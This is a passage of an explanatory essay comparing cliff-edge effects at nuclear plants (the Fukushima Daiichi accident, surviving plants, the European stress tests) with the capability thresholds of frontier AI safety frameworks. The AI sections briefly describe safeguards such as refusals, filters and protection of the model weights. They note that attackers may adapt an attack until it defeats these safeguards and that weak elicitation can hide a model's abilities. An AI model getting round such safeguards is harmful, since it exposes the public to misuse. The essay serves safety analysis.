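# Cliff-edge effects after Fukushima and what they mean for AI capability thresholds

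## What a design basis, a capability threshold and a cliff edge are

In nuclear engineering, a cliff-edge effect is an abrupt change from a safe state to a severely unsafe one, caused by a small change in conditions. The term became common after 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan and the cores of three of its six reactors melted. European regulators then asked how far conditions at each of their own plants could exceed what the designers had planned for before safety collapsed, and operators in several countries bought portable pumps and generators for such cases. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published safety rules, many of which depend on whether a system has reached a fixed level of dangerous ability, and these rules may have cliff edges too.

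### Cooling a reactor after shutdown

A power reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of uranium and plutonium nuclei in its fuel. Operators can stop fission within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, but the radioactive fragments left in the fuel continue to release heat as they decay. In uranium fuel that has run for two years, this decay heat is about 6.5 per cent of operating power immediately after shutdown, according to *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, a volume from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) put it below 1 per cent within a day, but 1 per cent of a large plant's 3-gigawatt thermal output is still 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour at atmospheric pressure.

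So cooling has to continue long after shutdown. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, lists three operations in *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*: injecting water, lowering the pressure and removing the heat. Lowering the pressure matters because most pumps cannot force water into a vessel at full operating pressure. The aim is cold shutdown, in which the water inside the reactor stays below 100°C.

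Most of this takes electricity. Alternating current drives the large pumps and normally comes from the grid, with on-site diesel generators as a backup. Batteries supply direct current to instruments and controls. The plant also needs a place to release its heat, usually the sea or a river, which engineers call the ultimate heat sink. A plant that loses both the grid and its backup generators is in station blackout. Some pumps run on the reactor's own steam and can keep working for a while, but operators who have also lost their batteries can barely monitor or control the reactor. At Fukushima Daiichi, as Japan's Ministry of the Environment describes it, the earthquake cut the external supply and the diesel generators started automatically. The tsunami then flooded generators and switchboards, every unit except Unit 6 lost alternating current, and the seawater pumps stopped.

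After such a loss, the water around the fuel heats up and boils away, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Core Cooling* explains, and the fuel rods end up uncovered unless someone replaces the water. Hot metal in the core then reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, which can explode. In the worst case the fuel melts, flows to the bottom of the steel vessel and burns through it. The coping time is the time between the loss of a protection and the point at which nobody can avoid serious damage any longer.

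### Design basis and defence in depth

Designers cannot protect a plant against every imaginable event, so they and the regulators agree on a list of events to design for. The 2022 safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that writes international safety standards for nuclear plants, defines the design basis as "the range of conditions and events taken explicitly into account in the design". The range may include a flood of a certain height or the break of a certain pipe. The plant must withstand everything in it without exceeding authorised limits. Designers check the plant against these events using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including the worst single failure in the safety systems meant to respond.

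Events more severe than these are beyond the design basis, whether they begin inside the plant or outside it. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) gives examples that include the stuck-open valve that began the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators' actions at Chernobyl in 1986 and the tsunami of 2011. In such cases the staff may have to improvise with equipment not designed for the purpose.

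*Considerations for the Practical Application of the Safety Requirements* (Yllera, 2015), by an IAEA safety specialist, calls the phrase "design basis of the plant" imprecise and sometimes misleading, because each structure, system and component has its own design basis. One building at a plant can therefore be ready for a given earthquake when another is not. The IAEA also widened the range of accidents considered in design in 2012, when its design standard, SSR-2/1, introduced a category of "design extension conditions". This category includes some accidents, such as station blackout, that had previously counted as beyond the design basis.

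Behind the design basis stands a second idea, defence in depth: several independent layers of protection, arranged so that one failure does not cause an accident. The IAEA distinguishes five levels:

- Level 1 prevents abnormal operation, through cautious design and good construction.
- Level 2 detects and controls abnormal operation before it becomes an accident.
- Level 3 controls accidents within the design basis, with engineered safety systems such as emergency core cooling.
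- Level 4 limits severe accidents and keeps the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, intact.
- Level 5 protects people outside the plant once a significant release has happened, for instance by evacuation.

The strength of the arrangement depends on the layers being independent. IAEA TECDOC-1791 (2016), which explains how to apply SSR-2/1, gives rough expectations for each layer. Level 3 should have to act no more than once in 100 years of a reactor's operation, and its safety systems should fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times when it does. Multiplying the two gives an accident that gets past those systems once in 100,000 to once in a million reactor-years. The multiplication is valid only if whatever triggers the need for level 3 does not also disable it. Suppose a flood that both triggers the need for level 3 and disables it hits a site once in 1,000 years.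 Accidents would then get past level 3 at least once in 1,000 years, which is 100 to 1,000 times more often, regardless of the quality of the individual pumps and generators.

Engineers call the loss of several protections at once through a single cause a common-cause failure. One occurred at Fukushima in 2011. The 2015 report by the Director General of the IAEA found that the tsunami challenged the first three levels of defence simultaneously, and that the means intended for level 4 were then unavailable. The levels cannot be fully independent. Yllera points out that they necessarily share the control room, the containment and the operators, so designers can only aim for as much independence as is practicable.

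### What makes an edge

The IAEA glossary defines a cliff-edge effect as a facility's abrupt shift into a severely abnormal state after only "a small deviation in a parameter" or a slight change in an input. In TECDOC-1791, a parameter can be a temperature or pressure, the condition of a piece of equipment, or the size of a natural hazard. The outcome has to be serious, such as the failure of a physical barrier, a severe accident or, at worst, a large release of radioactive material. Cliff edges are more likely where one parameter affects many systems at once, as when a flood exceeds the design value.

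WENRA, the association of European nuclear regulators, words the definition slightly differently, describing a cliff edge as a small change in a parameter that leads to a disproportionate increase in consequences. This test is looser, because a steep rise in consequences could meet it without any sudden change of state. Yllera notes that interpretations differ. The difference matters for AI, where a steep rise in risk may be easier to establish than a sudden change.

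AFCN's *“Belgian Stress tests” specifications* (2011) gives water overtopping a protective dike and batteries running out during a station blackout as examples of cliff edges. AFCN is Belgium's nuclear regulator, and the document is the Belgian version of the specification for the "stress tests", the European reassessment of reactors after Fukushima.

With the dike, the changing quantity is the height of the water. The ground behind the dike stays dry when the water is ten centimetres below the crest, but at ten centimetres above it, water runs into the plant area and may reach everything at ground level. In the second example, the changing quantity is time. A plant can reach a cliff edge while conditions outside hold steady if a protection runs out, as when the batteries go flat and the operators lose their instruments and controls.

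### Threshold, edge and margin

"Threshold", "cliff edge" and "margin" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A threshold here is a line that someone draws in a rule, such as the flood height that a regulator requires a plant to withstand. A cliff edge is a property of the system itself. Its location depends on the concrete, pumps and wiring, and it exists whether or not anyone has found it. Margin is the distance from the conditions that the designers assumed, or from present conditions, to the conditions at which a protection fails.

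The regulator of an imaginary nuclear plant requires protection against a 5-metre flood, and the top of the plant's sea wall is at 6 metres. The margin between the design flood and the cliff edge is 1 metre. On a calm day, with the water at 2 metres, the margin between the water and the edge is 4 metres. If geologists then find evidence of larger tsunamis and the regulator raises the design flood to 5.8 metres, the edge stays at 6 metres but the margin above the design flood shrinks to 20 centimetres. A plant can also comply with its rule and still be unsafe, if a forgotten cable duct lets water in at 4.5 metres.

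TECDOC-1791 shows uncertainty around both the calculated value of a parameter and the value at which the cliff edge occurs, so the distance between them is uncertain too. If the true design flood at the invented plant could be 0.6 metres higher or lower than 5 metres, and the wall could fail when the water is anywhere within 0.3 metres of its nominal height, the 1-metre margin could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9 metres.

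Equipment usually survives somewhat more than its design basis demands, largely because engineers assume unfavourable conditions and build to conservative rules. SSR-2/1 requires safety analysis to show that this margin is adequate to avoid cliff-edge effects. According to TECDOC-1791, analysts need not always locate the edge, since they may be able to show that it is far enough away without knowing exactly where it is. A margin against one hazard is not evidence of a margin against another. The Director General's report found no indication that the shaking at Fukushima Daiichi had affected the main safety features, and credited conservative earthquake design, but the original design had no comparable margin for extreme floods.

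### Frontier AI models, weights, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Most are large neural networks that developers train first to predict text and other data, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks such as writing and running software. Engineers choose a reactor's thermal power before they build it, but developers can only partly predict an AI model's abilities and learn much of what it can do by testing it. Testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability are called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is.

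A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it by further training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access over the internet can monitor how customers use the model, block some customers or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with a copy that someone else holds.

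A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A framework might set one at the point where a model can substantially help someone with little training make a biological weapon, or can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Some developers also set a lower alert level, which triggers preparation or closer testing. Unlike a flood height, which can be measured in metres, a capability threshold is usually described in words, so someone has to judge whether test results meet it.

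Safeguards are measures to prevent harm from a capable model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers. They also monitor accounts, restrict access to the riskiest functions and protect the model's weights from theft. Unlike a wave hitting a sea wall, a person trying to misuse a model may study a safeguard and change the attack until it works.

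### A threshold framework as a design basis

A framework of this kind rests on assumptions similar to those behind a reactor's design basis. The table is a rough comparison, and companies' documents differ in the details.

| What the authors assume | Reactor | AI model | How reality can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A flood no higher than the design value | Ability no greater than testers measured | A higher wave; a more able model than the tests indicated |
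| Source of the threat | Listed natural events and equipment faults | Attackers up to a certain skill and budget | An event missing from the list; a better-equipped attacker |
| Protections | Safety systems work, apart from one failure | Refusals, filters and security work as tested | A common-cause failure; one method that defeats several safeguards |

Suppose a developer's tests place a new model slightly below the threshold for help with biological weapons, and the company releases it with its ordinary safeguards. If the model is in fact slightly above the threshold, the developer has broken its own rule, or would have if it had known. But there is a cliff edge only if that small difference in ability greatly increases the danger, for example because it is all an attacker still needs to build a working weapon. If the danger grows smoothly with ability, a model just above the threshold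 is hardly more harmful than one just below it, and the error does little harm.

The same goes for the other two assumptions. Safeguards might weaken gradually under attack, or one new trick might get past most of what they were meant to block. Theft of the weights looks more like the dike, since a thief either has a complete copy or does not, but the harm that follows depends on what the model can do and who took it.

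We therefore need evidence on whether frameworks built on capability thresholds have cliff edges, where a small rise in ability, a single new attack or one stolen copy turns a tolerable risk into a severe one. If they do, we also need evidence on whether anyone can measure the distance to the edge before a model reaches it.

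## The accident record: Fukushima Daiichi and the plants that survived

Fukushima Daiichi was built on a bluff 30 to 35 metres above the sea. TEPCO cut the bluff down by more than 20 metres and built Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres and Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres. The pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood at 4 metres. (These heights are measured from a port datum 0.7 metres below mean sea level.) The second technical volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) attributes the decision mainly to cost, since it is cheaper to pump cooling water up to a low site. The builders also wanted firm ground under the reactors.

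TEPCO based its design flood on the 3.1 metres that a tide gauge 50 kilometres away recorded during the 1960 tsunami from Chile. Common practice elsewhere was to enlarge the worst recorded earthquake and assume that it happened as close to the plant as possible, but TEPCO's designers did neither. The licence still specified 3.1 metres in March 2011, although the company had recalculated the tsunami height several times.

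| Year | Basis of the height | Height | Margin below the ground of Units 1–4 | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m | 6.9 m | Licensed the plant on it |
| 2002 | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m | 4.3 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2008 | Trial: reconstruction of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7 m in front of Units 1–4 | 1.3 m | Further study |
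| 2008 | Trial: large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m | None; 5.7 m too high | Further study |
| 2009 | Standard method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | 3.9 m | Raised the pumps again |
| 2011 | The tsunami itself | 13.1 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m | None; up to 5.5 m too high | |

### Why the trial calculations changed nothing

In 2002, TEPCO used the standard method to run 145 simulations, varying the position, depth and angle of the fault. The method fixed in advance the zones where a large earthquake could start, and it had no such zone in the trench directly off Fukushima because the historical records contained no large earthquake there. More simulations of the same kind could not have exposed the mistake.

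The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, thought that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. TEPCO therefore simulated the earthquake that had caused a 38-metre tsunami further north in 1896 as if it had happened off Fukushima. This produced the 15.7-metre figure, at the southern end of the site. The other simulation was based on deposits left by the tsunami of 869. Its waves stayed below the main buildings but rose far above the level of the seawater pumps.

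TEPCO followed up on the results. In 2009 the utilities asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review its earthquake assumptions, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami measures. In the meantime it built nothing to protect against the higher waves. According to the IAEA, the company's reasons were that no one had a record of a magnitude-8 earthquake off Fukushima and that all the utilities used the standard method. The government's disaster council and the local prefectures had also left that part of the trench out of their own plans, and Japanese scientists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible there. The evidence on the tsunami of 869 was also incomplete, as three of five boreholes near TEPCO's two Fukushima plants contained no deposits.

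These reasons for doubting that a 15-metre wave would come were not foolish, but they gave no grounds for thinking that the plant would survive one. In such cases, the IAEA advises taking interim measures while experts still disagree.

Nobody outside TEPCO made it act either. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, knew of the reassessments made with the standard method, but TEPCO never formally submitted them and the agency never reviewed them. The safety reports the agency received in 2010 for Units 3, 4 and 5 did not cover tsunamis. That part was planned for completion by 2016.

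### The earthquake and the wave

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 also exceeded what TEPCO had prepared for. East–west shaking at Unit 2 peaked at 550 gal (a gal is an acceleration of one centimetre per second squared), against 438 gal in the design basis as revised in 2008. The excess was 15 per cent at Unit 3 and 21 per cent at Unit 5. The three running reactors, Units 1 to 3, shut down automatically, and when the plant lost grid power, the diesel generators took over as designed.

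The shaking did not seriously affect safety, and the IAEA rejects the suggestion in the Japanese parliament's report that the earthquake had already broken a pipe or disabled the generators at Unit 1. Japanese engineers calculated earthquake loads in several ways and designed for the worst result, so the structures had extra strength. By contrast, the IAEA describes tsunami protection as "quite sensitive to cliff edge effects", as with the overtopped dike described earlier.

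The first volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* shows how abruptly the flood crossed that edge. The first wave arrived at 15:27 with a run-up of 4 to 5 metres, and the breakwater held it back. The second arrived between 15:36 and 15:37 with a run-up of 14 to 15 metres. By then the ground had sunk about 0.66 metres. The water wrecked the seawater pumps of all six units and then flooded the reactor and turbine buildings.

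The site had 13 emergency diesel generators. Ten needed cooling water from the flooded seawater pumps. The other three were air-cooled and apparently survived the flood, but two of them fed power through switchgear in a basement that flooded. Only one generator, at Unit 6, still supplied electricity. In a few minutes the flood had overcome the first three levels of defence: the height of the site, the normal means of control and the emergency cooling.

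### Units 1, 2 and 3

Designers had expected the units to cope with a station blackout for eight hours. But at Units 1, 2 and 4, the flood also reached the batteries or their connections, and operators lost their instruments within 10 to 15 minutes.

**Unit 1** had an isolation condenser, in which steam from the reactor condenses in tubes inside a cold tank and flows back by gravity. The operators had shut it off just before the tsunami, as their procedures required, because it was cooling the reactor too fast. Its valves then lost power while closed. At 18:18 some indicator lamps came back and the operators opened the valves. They saw steam, then saw it stop, and closed the valves again. The core had gone without cooling since the tsunami. Workers spent four hours finding the water inlet among the debris and getting a fire engine to it. Fire engines began to inject water at 04:00 on 12 March,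 more than 12 hours after the blackout.

Unit 3 kept its batteries. A steam-driven pump ran until 11:36 on 12 March, and a larger system started an hour later. At 02:42 on 13 March the operators switched that system off because they feared that its turbine would break and leak radioactive steam. They planned to switch to a low-pressure fire pump, but the valves for lowering the reactor's pressure would not open. The pressure rose too high for the fire pump to inject water, and the core had no cooling for about seven hours.

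**Unit 2** was the luckiest for a while. Its operators had restarted the steam-driven pump before the power failed, and it ran without their control until about 13:00 on 14 March, much longer than the minimum of four hours its designers had counted on. When it stopped, the staff had to lower the reactor pressure and refuel fire engines that had run out of fuel, and seawater began to flow shortly before 20:00.

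Cooling ended at once in Unit 1, after about 35 hours in Unit 3 and after about 69 hours in Unit 2, although the same wave had hit all three. The times differed because of the position of some valves when the power failed and whether the batteries stayed dry.

### Power and water, ready after 24 hours

About an hour after the blackout, TEPCO sent for trucks carrying generators. The first arrived at around 22:00, and 23 were on site by 10:15 the next morning. Workers laid cables to an undamaged power panel in Unit 2, and at 15:30 on 12 March they had a low-voltage supply running to Unit 1. The fresh water for the fire engines had run out at 14:53, and a second crew had a line ready to inject seawater little more than half an hour later.

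At 15:36 the Unit 1 reactor building exploded because hydrogen had escaped from the core and collected under the roof. The explosion injured workers and scattered radioactive rubble, and debris damaged the hoses and cables before anyone could use them. Seawater did not reach the reactor until 19:04, by which time it had received no water for about four hours. The Unit 3 building exploded at 11:01 on 14 March. That blast damaged fire engines and hoses. It also closed a valve on the venting route that staff had prepared for Unit 2 as a precaution, and they could not reopen it.

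The lines almost certainly came too late for the fuel in Unit 1, since radiation in the building had pointed to core damage the evening before. But Units 2 and 3 were still cooling themselves at 15:36, and a steady supply of electricity might have helped the operators there. Portable equipment, the idea behind the later American FLEX programme, has a cliff edge in time because the accident it is meant to stop can destroy it. A failed reactor can also be the common cause that disables its neighbours.

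### Units and plants that survived

Unit 6 had the one working generator, which was air-cooled and stood in a separate building on higher ground. Unit 5 lost all alternating current but could draw power from Unit 6, because TEPCO had installed cables between pairs of units years earlier. Workers completed the connection about 16.5 hours after the blackout, and both reactors reached cold shutdown on 20 March. Both had also been shut down for inspection before the earthquake, so their fuel gave off much less heat, and they stood on ground 3 metres higher than Units 1 to 4. The surviving generator clearly mattered, but nobody can tell from this case whether it would have been enough for a reactor that had just been running at full power.

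Fukushima Daini, also run by TEPCO, is about 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, and its main buildings stand 12 metres above sea level. The tsunami was 9.1 metres high there, although water ran up to 14.5 metres in places. It was higher at Daiichi partly because of timing. TEPCO's studies found that waves from different parts of the fault arrived at Daiichi almost in step and reinforced each other, but did not do so at Daini. Daini also kept one power line from the grid. Three of its four reactors still lost their seawater cooling, and workers laid kilometres of temporary cable over the next two days to restore it.

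Onagawa, run by a different company, Tohoku Electric, was the nuclear plant closest to the epicentre. An IAEA mission (2012) reported a wave of 13.6 metres against a site elevation of 14.8 metres, a margin of 1.2 metres. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) gives 14.3 and 14.7 metres, which would leave 40 centimetres. If the margin was only 40 centimetres and the ground at Onagawa sank as far as it did at Daiichi, the wave would have been higher than the site. In *Successful Cold Shutdown of Onagawa*, Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata (2014), describing their own plant's response, attribute the shutdown to the height of the site, a working diesel generator at each unit and one surviving line from the grid.

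Even so, the sea got into Unit 2. The regulator had required new water-level sensors in the seawater intakes, but space there was short, so Tohoku Electric had put Unit 2's in the pit of a safety-related cooling pump. Tsunami pressure burst the sensor boxes open from below. Water ran through gaps around the pipes into the basement, rose to 2.5 metres and flooded one of two trains of cooling equipment, along with the cooling for two of the unit's three emergency diesels. Watertight doors leaked because they sealed against water from one side only. Water then entered the room of the second train, where staff kept it down with portable pumps. The reactor had only just begun to start up, so it needed little cooling. The IAEA called this a "common cause incident". The water's route resembles the forgotten cable duct in the imaginary plant described earlier, except that a safety improvement had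 created this one.

At Tokai Daini, further south, the Japan Atomic Power Company estimated a tsunami height of 4.9 metres in 2002. After the local prefecture published a new scenario in 2007, the company raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and built up the wall around its seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, between the two estimates. This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison with Daiichi. Japan Atomic Power acted on a revised estimate while the science was unsettled, but its revision was less than a metre, and TEPCO's would have been about ten metres.

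An earlier flood in France should have worried the nuclear industry. On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dikes of the Blayais plant. The water spread through service tunnels and flooded emergency pumps at two reactors and one of the two trains of pumps that carried heat from Unit 1 to the estuary. The other train stayed dry, the diesel generators worked when they were needed, and no fuel overheated. The operator, Électricité de France, had already decided to raise the dikes but had postponed the work.

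### What a handful of cases can show

These cases show that cliff edges exist in real plants and tend to lie where several protections share a floor, a pipe or a source of cooling water. They also show that a plant can pass close to an edge nobody knew about, as Onagawa's Unit 2 did. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people investigate the plants that flood or nearly flood, and the rest leave no record.

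The survivors also differ from Daiichi in too many ways to isolate a single cause. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the difference between Daiichi and Onagawa to TEPCO's safety culture. That may well be right, but Tohoku Electric's official design flood for Onagawa's first unit was only 2 to 3 metres, no higher than TEPCO's. Tohoku Electric did build higher, but it also had more reason to, since Onagawa's coast has a history of very large tsunamis and inlets that amplify them.

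In 2008, the trial calculation of 15.7 metres was one of several figures, and it seems prescient only in hindsight. It assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8 on a much smaller fault than the one that broke. The same calculation put the waves directly in front of Units 1 to 4 at no more than 9.3 metres, below ground level, with the highest water at the ends of the site. A wall built to those numbers might have protected the ends and left the middle open. The IAEA argues, however, that nobody needed hindsight to expect something worse, because the Pacific rim had produced earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in 1960 and 9.2 in 1964. I find this persuasive as a reason for watertight rooms and higher switchgear, which would have helped against a wave from any direction, but less persuasive as proof that TEPCO should have known the height.

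In 2006 TEPCO presented a trial estimate that a tsunami above 10 metres would hit Daiichi once in 100,000 to a million years, though it did not treat this as the actual frequency. If the true rate had been once in 100,000 years, the chance of such a wave during 40 years of operation would have been 0.04 per cent. The 2011 tsunami is therefore strong evidence that the estimate was too low, though weaker than it looks, since we are discussing Daiichi only because it flooded. With 200 sites facing the same odds for 40 years, the chance that at least one would flood is about 8 per cent.

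Accidents are therefore a slow and biased way to find cliff edges. The alternative is to assume that the protections fail, however unlikely that is, and work out what happens next. European regulators asked plant operators to do this within months of the Fukushima accident.

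## Deterministic tests of margin: the European stress tests

On 24 and 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, European Union leaders called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. They gave the task to the European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG). WENRA drafted a specification in April, and ENSREG and the Commission agreed on a text in May. According to ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012), no earlier multinational exercise had covered so many reactors. There were more than 140 in the EU alone, and Switzerland and Ukraine also took part.

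The stress tests were calculations and judgements, rather than physical trials, about what would happen to a reactor in an earthquake or flood. Inspections on foot supported them where necessary.

### Assuming that the protections fail

TEPCO had built no defences against a 15.7-metre wave because it doubted one would come. A deterministic test disregards such doubts. In the Belgian version of the specification, AFCN told operators to assume the loss of one line of defence after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss". It also told them to assume that the measures for managing the resulting accident would progressively fail.

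For electricity, the sequence had three steps:

1. The grid fails for several days. The operator states how long the plant's own generators can run without deliveries and what would extend that time.
2. The ordinary backup generators fail as well. The operator states how long the batteries last and how long the site can hold out before severe fuel damage becomes unavoidable.
3. Any backup source of a different kind fails too. The operator answers the same questions again.

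The cooling scenarios follow the same pattern. The plant first loses its main heat sink, such as the sea, and then any alternative as well, such as a lake or the air. In the last scenario, it loses the main heat sink during a station blackout.

Other assumptions came from the accident at Daiichi. Where one event could plausibly disable several units, the operator had to assume that it hit every reactor and every spent fuel store on the site at once, so no unit could rely on equipment from an undamaged one. The operator also had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site by road, rail or water for 72 hours, and that light portable equipment could arrive only after the first 24. Each reactor was assumed to start in the least favourable state that its operating rules allowed. The tests were more lenient about steam-driven pumps, which still counted as working if they needed none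 of the lost power and were designed to withstand the initiating event.

The operator then had to report each cliff edge, when it would occur, and what could prevent it. For a reactor core, the operator reported the time until the water fell to the top of the fuel and until the fuel began to degrade. For a spent fuel pool, the operator also reported the time until the water boiled and until too little was left to shield workers from radiation.

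Suppose a reactor's operator finds that the batteries will go flat after two hours and the fuel will overheat after three. The operator reports both times. A spare generator that takes four hours to fetch and connect would come too late to remove either cliff edge. A small charger stored beside the battery room, which two people can connect in an hour, would keep the batteries from going flat, but the fuel would still overheat after three hours unless a pump also delivered water.

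For floods, ENSREG asked operators to raise the assumed water level above the design flood in increments and look for cliff edges and remedies. The same exercise at Daiichi before 2011 would have shown the water reaching the seawater pumps first and then, a little above 10 metres, entering the buildings that held generators, switchgear and batteries. Operators can do this exercise without deciding which seabed fault could produce such a wave, a question TEPCO had spent years on.

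### Operators, regulators and foreign reviewers

The operators began their assessments in June 2011 and delivered final reports by 31 October. National regulators reviewed these, imposed further requirements where they saw fit and submitted national reports by 31 December. Experts from other countries then examined the national reports in a European peer review from January to April 2012.

France applied the method more widely. ASN, its nuclear regulator, required the assessment at all nuclear facilities, including fuel factories, where operators had to identify for themselves which severe accidents, some of them chemical, could lead to a cliff edge. ASN's procedure first checked whether a facility met its existing safety requirements, then examined how robust it was beyond them. This order matters because a calculated margin is not real if the equipment does not meet its specification.

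More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries took part in the peer review, and none reviewed their own country. They sent over 2,000 written questions and met in Luxembourg for two weeks in February, in separate teams for natural hazards, loss of safety systems, and severe accidents. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each of the 17 countries and visited one plant in each.

The specification allowed operators to use engineering judgement where they could not finish an engineering study by the deadline. Operators also had to label each supporting document as validated by a regulator during licensing, checked only by their own quality system, or neither.

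### Hours until the fuel overheats

The reviewers found that, almost everywhere, operators had properly analysed the loss of power and cooling. For most reactors, a station blackout was the worst case. If a reactor loses only its heat sink, the core heats slowly, because the pumps still run and can draw on water stored at the site.

How long a reactor can go without power before its core overheats depends heavily on its type. A pressurised-water reactor keeps the water in its core liquid under high pressure and passes the heat to a second circuit through steam generators. These are large vessels whose own water has to boil away before the core overheats. A boiling-water reactor makes steam in the reactor vessel itself. The table gives the typical times from blackout to core heat-up that ENSREG reported. Core heat-up is the point at which fuel exceeds its safe temperature and the first damage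 may appear.

| Reactor or equipment | Time without countermeasures | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Some boiling-water designs | 30–40 minutes | A steam-driven pump with water for more than 20 hours, then diesel-driven pumps |
| Large pressurised-water reactor at power | 1–4 hours | Diesel-driven pumps feeding the steam generators: more than 72 hours; adding fire-water pumps: 8–10 days |
| Pressurised-water reactor opened for refuelling | 1–3 hours | Avoiding states with little water over the fuel |
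| Small pressurised-water reactor | About 10 hours | |
| British-type advanced gas-cooled reactor | More than 10 hours | |
| Spent fuel pool holding an entire core | 7–9 hours until the fuel may be uncovered | Adding water |
| Batteries | 1–3 hours by design | 6–9 hours in realistic tests at some plants; up to 20 hours if staff switch off less important equipment |

Staff at a pressurised-water reactor can remove heat by using a pump that needs no electricity to feed water to the steam generators and letting the steam escape into the air. At a large plant, this moves the cliff edge from a few hours to more than three days, longer than the site is assumed to be cut off from outside help. For a boiling-water reactor that reaches the edge in 30 minutes, nothing brought from outside can help in time, so the first countermeasure has to be installed already and start almost at once.

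Battery life sets a second limit, even where the pumps run on steam or diesel. A plant may have water for 20 hours but run out of battery power for its reactor instruments after three.

ENSREG advised against ranking plants by these coping times, because operators had calculated them with different degrees of pessimism. The true times might be longer, sometimes considerably. In some cases staff seemed to have too little time to put countermeasures in place, but ENSREG argued that this need not mean core damage, since the calculations were conservative. That may be true of each of these plants, but the varying pessimism makes it impossible to tell a plant with a real cliff edge at one hour from one whose operator was cautious.

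The longer times in the right-hand column depend on valve positions and access to rooms, both of which the blackout itself can affect. Designers choose a position for each valve to take when it loses power, and the position that is safe in one accident can be wrong in another. For example, feedwater valves that close automatically to seal the containment also block the path staff would use to feed the steam generators. ENSREG also pointed out that electrically operated turnstiles could keep staff out of the rooms where they needed to turn valves by hand. It recommended that plants check for both problems systematically. The isolation condenser at Daiichi's Unit 1 had already failed to cool the reactor because its valves lost power while closed.

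Countries also defined the same terms differently. Some took "station blackout" to mean the loss of all alternating current, while others took it to mean the loss of only the supplies that protect against design-basis accidents. The reviewers had to check what each country meant by its terms to compare the calculations.

### Where operators did not look for the edge

The results for earthquakes, floods and extreme weather were much weaker. Most countries showed that their plants met the design basis for earthquakes and floods, and the reviewers found no indication that any plant violated its licensing requirements. But very few countries had searched for cliff edges beyond the design basis as ENSREG had asked, and most made only a general claim that margins existed. ENSREG noted that such a claim provides no basis for identifying useful improvements.

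Two established methods were available for earthquakes. A seismic margin assessment estimates the shaking that a plant can survive, and a probabilistic analysis estimates how often earthquakes would damage the core. Nearly half of the participating countries had used neither and instead cited generic margins, meaning the extra strength that structures of a given kind usually have. This strength is real, as the performance of Daiichi's buildings in the earthquake suggests, but a generic figure cannot show which badly anchored cabinet or unusually weak pipe support would fail first at a particular plant.

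Only a few countries raised the flood level step by step. Many others argued that a flood above the design basis was too unlikely to consider. The reviewers accepted this where geography, such as the height of the site, made such a flood practically impossible. Elsewhere they recommended that regulators ask for the analysis. The test was meant to exclude arguments from low probability, and the argument these countries made resembles TEPCO's about the trench off Fukushima. Some of them proposed improvements anyway, such as raising the openings to protected rooms or adding temporary dams, on the basis of what ENSREG called "subjective consideration".

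The assessments of extreme weather were the weakest. Some countries relied on recent weather records, which is less demanding than good practice, and the reviewers found little evidence that anyone had assessed margins.

ENSREG attributed this mainly to the short timetable, together with immature methods and the lack of any regulatory requirement to look beyond the design basis. Another reason is probably that the edge is harder to find for earthquakes and floods than for a loss of power. An engineer can simply postulate a blackout, then work out how long the core lasts from the decay heat and the amount of water, both of which the operator knows well. Finding the edge for an earthquake requires knowing how strong hundreds of separate items are. Finding it for a flood requires inspecting the plant for every door, duct and drain through which water could enter. The intake sensor boxes that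 let the sea into Onagawa's Unit 2 would have been hard to find without such an inspection.

### The critics' case and the regulators' answer

Critics had objected to the method before the first results were final. In *The European “Stress test” for Nuclear Power Plants*, a study for the Greens in the European Parliament, Renneberg (2011) asked how far the specification met the leaders' call for a comprehensive risk assessment and proposed measures to make up for its shortcomings. In *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, commissioned by Greenpeace, Wenisch and Becker (2012) adopted much of his argument and examined a dozen sites.

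Their first complaint was about the test's scope. It did not examine the ageing of pipes, vessels and cables, the quality of staff training or the management of safety. It assumed that the equipment was in place and free of defects, and it did not require operators to analyse an aircraft crash. ENSREG answered that security threats, including crashes, lay outside its mandate and belonged to a separate working group of member states. Wenisch and Becker called this misleading because an aircraft can also hit a reactor by accident, and they were right that the cause of a crash does not change its effect on the concrete. A wider scope was possible, since the Belgian regulator, AFCN, added terrorist attacks and other man-made events to its list.

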